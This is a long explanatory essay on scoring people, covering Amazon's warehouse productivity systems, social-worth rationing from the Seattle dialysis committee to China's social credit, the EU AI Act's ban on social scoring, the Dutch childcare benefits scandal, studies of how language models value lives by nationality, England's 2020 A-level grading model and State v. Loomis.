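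Amazon measures a worker's rate, the number of tasks she completes per hour. On some packing machines the expected rate was 600, or one item every six seconds. Amazon also measures takt time, the number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over a whole shift, and his average included the time he spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a faulty machine. Under that rule, a worker who normally scans an item every 11 seconds would need about 55 minutes at that speed to get her average back to 13 after a ten-minute breakdown.

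A third measure, "time off task", records gaps in activity. Amazon used to start counting after five unplanned minutes between scans. It now counts idle time only when a worker has more than an hour of it unexplained in a shift. These measures approximate effort reasonably well when work runs smoothly, but poorly when a conveyor belt stops or a colleague needs help.

Freelance platforms judge workers largely by customers' ratings. A rating stands in for reliability, but the platform decides how much an old review affects a worker's place in search results. Qinlei Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes workers who stay on a platform for months while invitations gradually stop coming. Falling demand or a lower ranking could explain this, but the worker usually can't tell which. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers restrictions on access to assignments,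 though it is hard to challenge a decision that no one made at any single moment.

### The Baltimore warehouse

The best-known case of dismissal by software became public because a dismissed worker complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that enforces labour law. A lawyer for Amazon replied in a letter dated 4 September 2018, which The Verge obtained. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) describes the letter's account of a warehouse in Baltimore.

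According to the letter, Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* reports that Amazon said it based productivity goals on factors such as customer demand and location, and changed them only when more than 75% of a site's workers were meeting them.

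The system also issued warnings for time off task. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* explains that managers asked workers each day about unexplained absences and could stop a warning if they accepted the answer. According to the letter, the system fired workers after several warnings.

Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time workers in 2019, according to an extract from The Verge in Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*. These figures suggest that Amazon was dismissing more than 10% of the warehouse's full-time workers a year for low productivity.

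Amazon told CBS News it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed employees (*Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*). It said that its own lawyer's letter was wrong and that it was correcting the record. It added that supervisors could override the process, that the slowest 5% of workers received retraining, that workers could appeal, and that dismissals had fallen over the previous two years.

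The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since in both, software started the process and a manager could at least stop a warning. How automatic the dismissals were depends on how often managers stepped in, and none of the reported statements gives that figure. We also can't tell from the 300 dismissals how many were mistaken, or how many people a supervisor without the software would have dismissed.

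Amazon disciplined workers often in New York as well as in Baltimore. At a New York warehouse with about 5,300 employees, it issued more than 13,000 disciplinary notices in the year to April 2020, according to Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022). One worker's notice listed 22 errors, including counting 19 products in a bin that held 20.

Amazon told the Senate committee that it compares workers each week with others doing the same job at the same site. The slowest 5% may face discipline, though Amazon says dismissals are very rare. A purely relative standard would put the same share of people at risk however fast the whole site worked. In 2020, Amazon softened this by singling out only those in the slowest 5% who also worked at half the expected rate or less.

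Having a manager involved doesn't guarantee leniency. In December 2023, a worker in a million-square-foot warehouse explained that 48 minutes of idle time came from several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34. Some warnings reached workers more than ten days after the event, when it is hard to remember what caused a gap. One worker carried a notebook to keep a record.

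Managers, not just software, put pressure on workers. When Amazon paused discipline for speed and quality early in the pandemic, an internal team noticed that managers issued more notices for behaviour, attendance and safety. Removing the productivity score might not have made these managers less inclined to punish people.

### Employers in America and Europe

In the summer of 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at 6,047 firms in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain about algorithmic management tools. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the findings, and *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) gives many of the figures. In the United States, 90% of firms used some form of algorithmic management, compared with between 76% and 81% in each European country,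 but the uses differed greatly.

| Firms using software to… | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Show staff a performance leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |

In Japan, only 1% used software to sanction workers. The OECD attributes the gap between America and Europe mainly to regulation. That is plausible, but a survey in six countries can't separate the effect of the law from that of other differences, such as the strength of unions. Managers may also disagree about whether software "sanctions" someone when it produces a report that a person acts on. Even so, such disagreements would have to be very common to produce a gap of 67% to 4%.

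Most algorithmic management tools are not AI. A warehouse can use simple software to count a worker's scans, compare the total with a target and print a warning, so laws that apply only to AI may miss many of these tools.

Managers often said that the tools improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction. They also said that it was unclear who was accountable, that they could not easily follow the tools' logic, and that the tools did not protect workers' health well enough. Managers with these doubts are often the ones a worker must persuade when she objects to a score.

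### Effects on workers

Software makes some judgements more consistent. A supervisor who dislikes someone can't lower her scan count, and good workers whom a manager overlooks can cite their figures. Software may also raise output. According to an internal Amazon auditing system, workers who played speed games at their stations became 20% more productive over time than those who did not, although faster workers may have been keener to play.

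Surveys of workers link algorithmic control and monitoring to harm. A study of Swedish warehouse workers published by FEPS, a centre-left think tank, found that those under more algorithmic control felt less autonomy, less trust and a greater workload. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family.

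These are correlations, and firms that already put heavy pressure on staff may be more likely to buy monitoring software. But a 2020 internal Amazon report linked discipline for speed and quality to workers' stress and fear of dismissal. The harm seems to depend on how firms introduce the tools. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, cites Nordic evidence that the effects are milder where workers have real influence over company decisions. An OECD experiment in three German firms, which Aloisi and De Stefano mention, found that consultation with workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains.

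A score can also improve while the work gets worse. Some workers told the Senate committee that they could not meet their rates and still lift and bend the way their training required. Their scan counts would measure only the extra speed. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, but Amazon says they are nearly as safe as the average. Neither comparison isolates the effect of software, because a supervisor with a stopwatch could demand the same pace.

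The same data could make the work safer. Project Elderwand, an internal Amazon study, estimated how many items a worker could pick before the repetition risked injuring their back. It found that workers regularly exceeded that limit and proposed a way to keep them below it. According to the committee, Amazon rejected the proposal and continued with short breaks, although it had found that they did not reduce such injuries.

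## Is it ever right to score a person's social worth?

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or traits across many areas of life and treating them better or worse accordingly. Amazon's rate for a packer, by contrast, covers one job and stops mattering when she leaves it. Software makes social scoring easier, but a committee in Seattle came close to it by hand in the early 1960s.

### The Seattle committee

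In 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner found a way to connect patients to a dialysis machine repeatedly, so that people whose kidneys had failed could live for years. The city's new dialysis centre had far too few places for the patients who needed them. Doctors ruled out anyone they thought medically unsuitable, and then a committee of seven anonymous citizens chose among the rest. Its members considered a candidate's age, marriage, children, income, education and job, as well as past and likely future service to the community.

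Critics attacked the procedure fiercely and called the second group the "God committee", as *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* recounts. Some complained that the members favoured people like themselves. David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier joked in 1968 that a Thoreau with bad kidneys should avoid the region. Candidates also had no published standard to meet. Others objected to judging social worth at all, because they did not think anyone's claim to be rescued depended on being useful. The ethicist James Childress proposed a lottery among the medically suitable.

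Seattle was not unusual. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, reports that the London doctor Stanley Shaldon thought long-term dialysis best suited people with a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income. Some of these criteria were practical, since patients had to get to a machine or have somewhere to put one, but they also made comfortable people more likely to live.

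In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance programme, to almost every American with kidney failure, and coverage began in 1973. According to *The Grand Challenge of Nephrology*, this was the first time treatment for a specific disease became an entitlement. Congress ended the judging of patients' social worth by paying for more dialysis machines, although nobody had found a better way to judge it.

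Money can't do the same for donated organs, so someone still has to choose. The network that runs American organ allocation excludes social worth, partly because it considers worth a matter of opinion or luck. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds* disputes this, arguing that an account of social worth could be as defensible as a medical criterion, and that luck also affects who has good medical prospects. The point about luck seems right, but a committee can't check a judgement of worth the way doctors can check a forecast of survival.

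The same issue returned with Covid-19, when American states drew up rules for rationing ventilators. *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* describes how the federal civil rights office responded that hospitals should not deny care to disabled people because of judgements about their relative "worth". In all these cases the remedy was an impersonal rule that ignored most of a patient's individual characteristics. People who now object to software because it can't take the whole person into account are asking for a kind of judgement that the Seattle committee tried to provide.

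### Three objections to a general score

The most basic objection to scoring social worth is that people have equal moral standing. One person can be a better driver or a more reliable borrower than another, but that does not give her a stronger right to a fair trial or an ambulance. A score that determined who got these things would make basic standing something people have to earn. The objection does not rule out scoring people for jobs or loans, which nobody is owed simply as a person.

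Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods have different meanings, and that each should go to people for reasons that fit its meaning: medical care to the sick, public office to the qualified, and luxuries to whoever can pay for them. In his view, large inequalities within one sphere may be tolerable, but it is unjust for success in one sphere to bring advantage in the others, as when a rich man gets a judgeship because of his money or a judge gets her child into a good school because of her office. A general score would work like a currency for such exchanges, since points earned by volunteering could shorten a wait for housing.

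Walzer's argument depends on people agreeing where one sphere ends and another begins. A landlord has a good reason to ask whether an applicant paid her last rent. It is less clear whether he may also look at her unpaid phone bills, though a statistician might show that they predict missed rent. Walzer would presumably reply that a correlation does not determine what housing is for, but someone would still have to decide that.

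A general score also makes it harder to start again. A man who was unreliable at 25 can move to another town, where his new employer knows only how he works now. If his score follows him, every new employer will judge him partly by his past. Lawmakers have long given up some accuracy to prevent this. American credit agencies, for example, must delete most negative entries after seven years, though an old default presumably still helps predict whether someone will repay. Caixin Global's *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (2025) describes a one-time policy that let people clear overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan from their credit records if the debts dated from 2020 to 2025 and they repaid in full by 31 March 2026.

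### Rationing and narrow scores

Institutions sometimes have to rank people, and those that refuse to do it openly still do it. The public health service in South Africa's Western Cape cannot offer dialysis to everyone who needs it. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes how doctors, patients, lawyers and laypeople there wrote a priority list based mainly on how well a patient was likely to do after a transplant. The methods are public, and patients can appeal.

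Even so, social factors carry some weight in those rules. At Groote Schuur, a Cape Town hospital with 152 dialysis places, the committee that allocated them also used a social worker's psychosocial assessment, according to *Disparities in dialysis allocation*, an audit of cases from 2008 to 2012. Someone with no stable home may well do worse on dialysis. A rule that counts this against patients can save more lives but still give poor people lower priority, much as Shaldon's criteria did.

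Narrow scores can also help people get services they would otherwise be refused. Before credit scoring, a borrower often needed a bank manager who knew her family or liked her manner. A score based on her repayment record lets her borrow from a lender who has never met her. Formulas also tend to predict better than experts, so lenders who use them will probably refuse fewer good borrowers.

This is a defence of narrow scores only. Suppose one woman always repays her debts but drives badly, and another drives well but defaults. A general score might give them both 70 out of 100. A lender or car insurer who relied on that score would treat them alike, although each could have told them apart by checking the relevant record. So for most purposes, merging the records makes predictions less accurate and also raises Walzer's objection. The harder cases are narrow scores that spread to other uses,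 as when American employers check an applicant's credit report.

### China's social credit system

China's "social credit" is a label for several programmes that work quite differently from one another, which the government set out to develop together in a 2014 plan. Contrary to the popular account, no national system gives every citizen a single score that rises with good deeds and falls with bad ones.

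The part of China's social credit system with the most serious effects on individuals is a blacklist that the Supreme People's Court has run since 2013. It names people who have failed to obey a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt that the court believes they could pay. They cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets or send their children to expensive private schools. By late 2023 the list held about 8.5 million people. People on the list are not scored; they are simply on it or not. It may be reasonable to stop someone who claims to have no money from spending it on luxuries, but the school rule also penalises a child who owes nothing.

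A much larger part of the system concerns companies. Regulators keep records of tax, safety and other violations, and the tax authority grades firms. The planning agency publishes a list of the penalties that officials may impose. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains how a company can apply to have negative records removed under rules in force since 1 April 2026. When the agency issued trial rules on removing records three years earlier, it said it would not punish anyone permanently, according to China Justice Observer (2023).

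Local pilots come closest to the popular image. The coastal city of Rongcheng started residents on 1,000 points, added points for volunteering and deducted them for offences such as traffic violations. Other cities mainly offered small rewards, such as discounts. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities that penalties needed a basis in law. Sesame Credit added to the confusion abroad, but it is a private scheme, offered by an affiliate of the retailer Alibaba, that people join to avoid paying deposits.

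The government still wants to unify the system's parts. A March 2025 guideline calls for unified rules covering every type of entity, and Beijing Review, a state magazine, presents it mainly as a way to build a single national market. But a general social credit law has been in draft since November 2022, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, describes a Communist Party vision of technology as a tool of government that has often clashed with how the system works in practice. That gap is reassuring about the present, but the party has not given up the vision.

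In a 2018 survey of 2,209 Chinese internet users by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 80% approved of social credit systems and about 1% disapproved. Richer and better-educated people were more supportive, and they may also have expected to do well under such systems. Respondents in an authoritarian state may not answer frankly, and many then knew social credit mainly through commercial apps. In a later experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, support fell among Chinese students who were told that the state could use the system for repression. The 80% therefore reflects approval of the system people had heard of more than approval of everything it could be used for.

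### The European ban

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act bans some social scoring. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 7% of its global annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* covers the article and the guidelines in detail.

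The ban covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system for social scoring, whether a public authority or a private company. It doesn't cover scoring done by hand, so a European town could run a points system like Rongcheng's on paper without breaking this article, though it might well break data protection law.

The system must also evaluate or classify people, or groups of people, over a certain period, so a single rating from one setting is not enough. It must base this on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including characteristics it has only inferred or predicted. The Commission reads "social behaviour" broadly enough to include paying debts and using services. Scores such as those of the German credit agency SCHUFA can therefore count as an evaluation, though that alone does not make them illegal.

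Finally, the score must lead to worse treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one where the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The first condition comes close to writing Walzer's objection into law. The score need not be the only cause, so adding a human reviewer does not avoid the ban if the score still plays a significant part. Buying the score from another organisation does not avoid it either.

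Pairing the Commission's examples makes the boundary easier to see.

| | Prohibited | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A tax office selects people for inspection by their social habits and internet connections | A company looks for fraud in relevant transactions on its own service |
| Insurance | A life insurer uses unrelated spending data from a bank to refuse cover | A car insurer adjusts premiums in proportion to recorded driving |
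| Credit | An agency judges housing-loan applicants by unrelated personal traits | A lender uses relevant financial records |

Everything in the right-hand column must still comply with other laws. The ban also doesn't cover customers' ratings of drivers unless a company combines them with other data in an AI system that meets the ban's conditions.

What the article prohibits depends mostly on the words "unrelated" and "disproportionate", which courts have so far done little to interpret. A vendor will argue that any data that improve its predictions are related to the purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under the article when it published its analysis. Companies may have dropped the worst practices, but the lack of enforcement is weak evidence of that because regulators gained their enforcement powers only in August 2025.

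### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

One of the Commission's examples of prohibited scoring, based on a real case, is a tax authority that uses low income or nationality to profile child benefit recipients for fraud.

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks their entitlement later. From 2013 the tax office used a model, trained on past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, to score the risk that a new application was incorrect. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a parent's score. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was discriminatory and unlawful. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, which the office could have checked without using nationality to predict errors. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials did not learn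 why the model had given an application a high score.

The office also kept a register of fraud signals, the FSV, with data from its own systems, other authorities and third parties. The data protection authority found that the register had no legal basis.

A high score led only to a check. It was the recovery rule that ruined families. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs, the office demanded the whole year's benefit back. A mother who had received €12,000 and was missing receipts for €300 could have to repay the full €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The office also treated many such parents as fraudsters and refused them ordinary payment plans. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

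Wang and colleagues' figure of 30,000 wrongly accused parents now looks low. About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. Not all of them qualified. Written answers published by the Dutch senate, Eerste Kamer (2026), give an average payment of about €40,400 and a total of over €1.7 billion paid by the end of 2025, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims. The model did not select all of these victims, because fraud teams also investigated entire childcare agencies and stopped payments to their clients.

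About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000. Since the average was €40,400, the others must have received about €56,000 on average. The state has also cancelled public debts from the period, according to another document on Officiële Bekendmakingen. Officials had assessed nearly every application by the end of 2025, but some parents are still seeking compensation for further damage. According to a letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the share of parents who object to their assessment fell from 24% to 17% after the agency took steps to reduce objections. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that parents are more satisfied. The government hopes to settle those objections by the end of 2026.

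The AI Act's ban would now probably cover the nationality scoring, but it would not cover the recovery rule. If the tax office had picked parents for checks by lottery, fewer of those it ruined would have been foreign, but a missing receipt would have cost each of them just as much. Australia's Robodebt scheme didn't score anyone's worth, yet it pursued people for debts they did not owe. An impersonal rule was a good answer to the Seattle committee, but such a rule can be as cruel as a committee if nobody is allowed to make exceptions.

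### How language models trade off lives

The Dutch model used nationality because people had supplied it as an input, but a language model might favour some nationalities without anyone deciding that it should. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones.

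They did not get these numbers by asking for them. They gave the model pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or some number from another, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question many times and swapped the order of the options. From the share of times the model picked each option, they estimated a utility for every outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome over others. Then they fitted a curve for each country:

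*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

*N* is the number of lives, *a* measures how strongly the choices respond to that number, and *b* sets the country's starting level. The exchange rate is the number of American lives that gives the same utility as one Japanese life. If both countries have the same *a*, the rate is e raised to the power (*b* for Japan − *b* for America)/*a*. With a gap of 2.3 between the two starting levels, the rate is about ten to one if *a* is 1 and about a hundred to one if *a* is 0.5. A modest difference between countries can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate when a model's choices respond weakly to the number of lives saved.

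The results also depend on the wording. The original prompt had the model choose which state of the world it would prefer, without stating that the people in the other option would die. A critic who reran the experiment with the published code got a rate of about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, which fell to 1.7 when he stated the deaths explicitly. Mazeika replied that the model was meant to compare two pieces of news, and reported that the rates came much closer to one-to-one when models could reason before answering.

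Forcing a model to choose may also create a ranking that would not otherwise exist. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o rated lives of all nationalities equally when it had a neutral option, but ranked them when that option was removed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that 24 models, when asked for their preferences on other value questions, gave neutral answers at least 48% of the time if these were available. However, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that a neutral option rarely changed measured social bias by more than five percentage points. That study tested stereotypes rather than how models value lives, but it is a reason not to assume that a neutral answer means no bias.

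Newer models have the same trouble with exact numbers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and the order of lives from different regions was among the less stable parts of the ranking. These differences remained even though the models could reason before choosing.

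Mazeika and colleagues argued that larger models have more coherent preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by writing seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and comparing them all with the same alternative. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure.

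The ten-to-one figure is therefore a poor guide to what a model would do with real people. There is better evidence that models can favour some countries over others, though the direction and size of the bias vary with the model and the task. An employer that screens applicants with a language model would learn more by changing only the nationality on real CVs, running both versions through the exact prompt it uses, and comparing the scores.

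## Is it unfair to judge a person by what similar people did?

An applicant with a gap in her career may get a low score because earlier employees with gaps sold less than their colleagues. She could object that the employer has not treated her as an individual, because its prediction about her rests on the conduct of strangers who share her recorded features. She could object even if those features aren't sensitive ones such as race or nationality, and even if the model predicts well on average.

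Some lawyers base this objection on dignity. McGregor (2018), in *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Eyal Benvenisti's view that dignity requires the law to treat each person as unique, which conflicts with sorting people into groups by predetermined factors. Taken literally, that view would rule out a minimum driving age. *Differences that make a difference* offers a sympathetic example of the complaint, in which an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children asks an employer not to judge her by her group. But it also describes profiling as something all humans do. If so, people who object to it have to explain why some cases are wrong and others are not.

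### England's 2020 A-level grades

English pupils usually take A levels at 18, and university places often depend on the grades. When the government cancelled the 2020 exams because of Covid-19, the exam regulator, Ofqual, had schools submit the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, along with a ranking of the pupils. The teachers' grades were generous and would have put 37.7% of entries at A or A*, the top two grades, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Ministers wanted results in line with earlier years, so Ofqual used the statistical model it describes in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

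For all but small classes, the model set aside the teachers' grades and kept only their ranking. It worked out what share of a school's pupils should get each grade or better in a subject:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in the previous three years. The model then adjusts for whether this year's class is stronger than the earlier ones. It predicts the share for this year's class (*q*) and for the earlier classes (*p*) from pupils' results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, using national data on how pupils with those results do at A level. Some pupils have no GCSE record, so *r* makes the adjustment smaller when fewer pupils have one.

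In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils got an A*. This year's class had slightly better GCSEs, which raised the figure to 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. In a class of 35 that was 2.8 pupils, so the top three in the ranking got an A*. The other pupils got the remaining grades in rank order.

| | A* | A | B | C | D | E | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past pupils, out of 89 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 28 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
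| Ranks that get the grade in 2020 | 1–3 | 4–8 | 9–17 | 18–28 | 29–32 | 33–34 | 35 |

The pupil ranked last fails, even if her teacher expected her to pass. A final step moved some pupils who were close to a boundary, to bring the national totals into line.

Suppose nobody at a school has got an A* in three years, and this year's class of 30 includes one exceptional pupil. Her GCSEs are in the top tenth nationally. The class otherwise matches earlier ones, which had a pupil from the fifth tenth in her place. In Ofqual's example data, 36.1% of pupils with GCSEs like hers get an A*, compared with 0.5% of pupils in the fifth tenth. Her presence therefore raises the class's predicted share of A* grades by 35.6/30, or about 1.2 percentage points. In a class of 30, that is about 0.36 of a pupil, which rounds to none. Even if her teacher ranks her first and predicts an A*, she will get an A at best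 unless the final national adjustment raises her grade.

A school that was improving fast had a similar problem, because Ofqual had decided that the model would not reflect trends.

### Why the grades did not last

Pupils got their results on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. After protests, the government reversed course within days. Pupils could keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, as The Independent's *Ofqual suggests online exams could be option next summer* reports. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland withdrew similar models.

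Part of the anger was about social class. Ofqual could not run the model reliably on very small classes, so it relied more on their teachers' generous grades, and small classes are common in private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Yet Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told Parliament that the strongest pupils in disadvantaged areas did relatively better under the model than under the teachers' grades alone (Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*). Even if the model reduced the gap between groups, it could still give an exceptional pupil too low a grade.

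Ofqual had expected that problem. Taylor said the problem of "bright students in historically low attaining schools" affected about 0.2% of grades, and that an appeals process was meant to correct them. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes how Ofqual tried to find such pupils before results day. Searching by unusual GCSE results flagged 0.4% of entries, and searching by unusual teacher grades flagged 0.3%, but Ofqual could not tell which of those entries the model had graded too low. The model was equally unreliable for weak pupils at strong schools, who may have got better grades than they would have earned, but few people complained about that.

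According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the British regulators did little human review of individual results before releasing them. Taylor doubted that a better algorithm would have made the results much more acceptable. He concluded that the public will not trust a grading system unless it gives pupils "the ability to affect their fate" in a fair test.

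### What does treating someone as an individual require?

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives the most permissive answer. Under his 2011 definition, which Munch and Knudsen quote in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, we treat a person as an individual if we take account of all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. On this view, we may use statistics about other people, but it is wrong to rely on them alone when better evidence is available, as when an admissions officer guesses at an applicant's character from his name and doesn't read his CV.

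By that standard, Ofqual has a partial defence. It decided against grading each pupil from her own GCSEs because the correlation between GCSE and A-level results is only 0.57 to 0.71, which leaves at least half the variation unexplained. It also had reason to distrust the teachers' grades. If a teacher predicted an A* and the model allowed an A, nobody could tell from the files whether the pupil would have got the A* or the teacher was being optimistic. But Ofqual accepted that a prediction is more believable when the school's other predictions look accurate. It had that information about every school, and the model did not use it when capping a strong pupil's grade in a larger class.

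Benjamin Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen has described a general duty to be careful with evidence, which doesn't explain why the admissions officer's mistake is an insult. On his account, treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy. Whoever judges a person should give reasonable weight to what she has made of her life through her own choices, and should not treat her future choices as if others had already made them for her. Munch and Knudsen reply that this is too broad, since wrongly locking someone up disrespects her autonomy without necessarily ignoring her individuality. They would ask instead whether the judgement tracks the person's agency, meaning what she herself believes, wants and does.

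On either view, the ranking counts in Ofqual's favour, because teachers based it on what they knew of each pupil. Two years of hard work could move a pupil from tenth to first. Once she was first, though, more work could gain her almost nothing, because the top pupil's grade depended mostly on pupils who had already left. This seems to be much of what pupils found unfair, and Eidelson explains it better than Lippert-Rasmussen does.

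Renée Jorgensen starts from criminal law, where a false positive can mean a police search or longer custody. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), she treats the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of living under law. Her view allows statistical prediction only if people can anticipate which features will count against them and can act to avoid having them. People can't avoid having grown up in a poor neighbourhood, for example, the way a driver can avoid a record of speeding. She also objects to using signs of disadvantage as evidence that someone will break the law.

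The model does worse by Jorgensen's standard than by Lippert-Rasmussen's. Her question about who bears the burden concerns courts, but it applies well to schools too. Keeping national grades stable created a burden, and some of it fell on strong pupils at weak schools, while small classes largely escaped it. The regulators did not publish the full method in advance, and even a pupil who had known it could not have changed her school's results from 2017.

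### Human judges generalise too

A teacher who predicts a B is also relying on past pupils. Tes, an education magazine, reported that Ofqual later found the link between pupils' earlier results and their grades was slightly stronger in 2020 than in previous years. One possible reason is that teachers relied too much on earlier results. Another is that the grades they gave weren't affected by luck on exam day.

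Huq uses this point against a general right to a human decision. Software can use detailed evidence about one person, and an official can decide by stereotype, so a human's decision doesn't necessarily rest more on individual evidence than a machine's. Good judgement often rests on sound generalisations too. If statistics about a population can justify making everyone wear a seatbelt, he sees no obvious reason why they can't inform a bail decision.

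Huq takes seriously the distinction between statistical evidence and evidence that depends on what actually happened. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue, and a friend who walks past sees that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been red. Statistical evidence is like the owner's belief, because it would be the same whatever had happened. This matters when a court decides whether someone committed a crime. If courts punished people on statistics alone, obeying the law would not protect them, so punishment would deter less. Huq answers that deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's, and that governments mostly use machine learning for predictions anyway.

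The 2020 A-level grades are hard to classify simply as predictions. A grade normally certifies what a pupil did in an exam, but these were predictions that universities would read as certificates. Huq also seems too quick to treat the interest in sensitive evidence as the state's alone. A pupil has her own reasons to want a grade that would have been different if she had learned more or less, since otherwise she has little incentive to work for it.

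This also explains why people tolerate larger surprises in a normal year. In an older study of A levels cited by Ofqual, 8.8% of results were two or more grades away from the teacher's estimate. The model moved a smaller share of results that far in 2020. Other people's results always have some influence, because exam boards use national statistics to help set grade boundaries every year, but in a normal year the pupil's own paper determines whether she is above or below the boundary.

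### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis made the complaint in court. Prosecutors in Wisconsin had charged him over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial risk score, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

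Loomis argued that his sentence violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the vendor kept its method secret, that his sentence was not individual because the score described how people like him had behaved, and that the score took his sex into account. In 2016 the state's supreme court rejected all three arguments. It accepted that he might have had a case about individual sentencing if the score had been the deciding factor, but thought a judge who considered the score alongside other evidence would know more about the defendant. This reasoning is close to Lippert-Rasmussen's position.

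The court did limit how judges may use such scores. A score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges, among other things, that it identifies groups of high-risk offenders rather than a particular high-risk person. Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge in the loop.

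Judges may still use a score to send a low-risk offender to a programme instead of prison, or to set the conditions of supervision. They may also cite a high score alongside other reasons for a harsh sentence. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and a defendant has almost no way to test such a statement.

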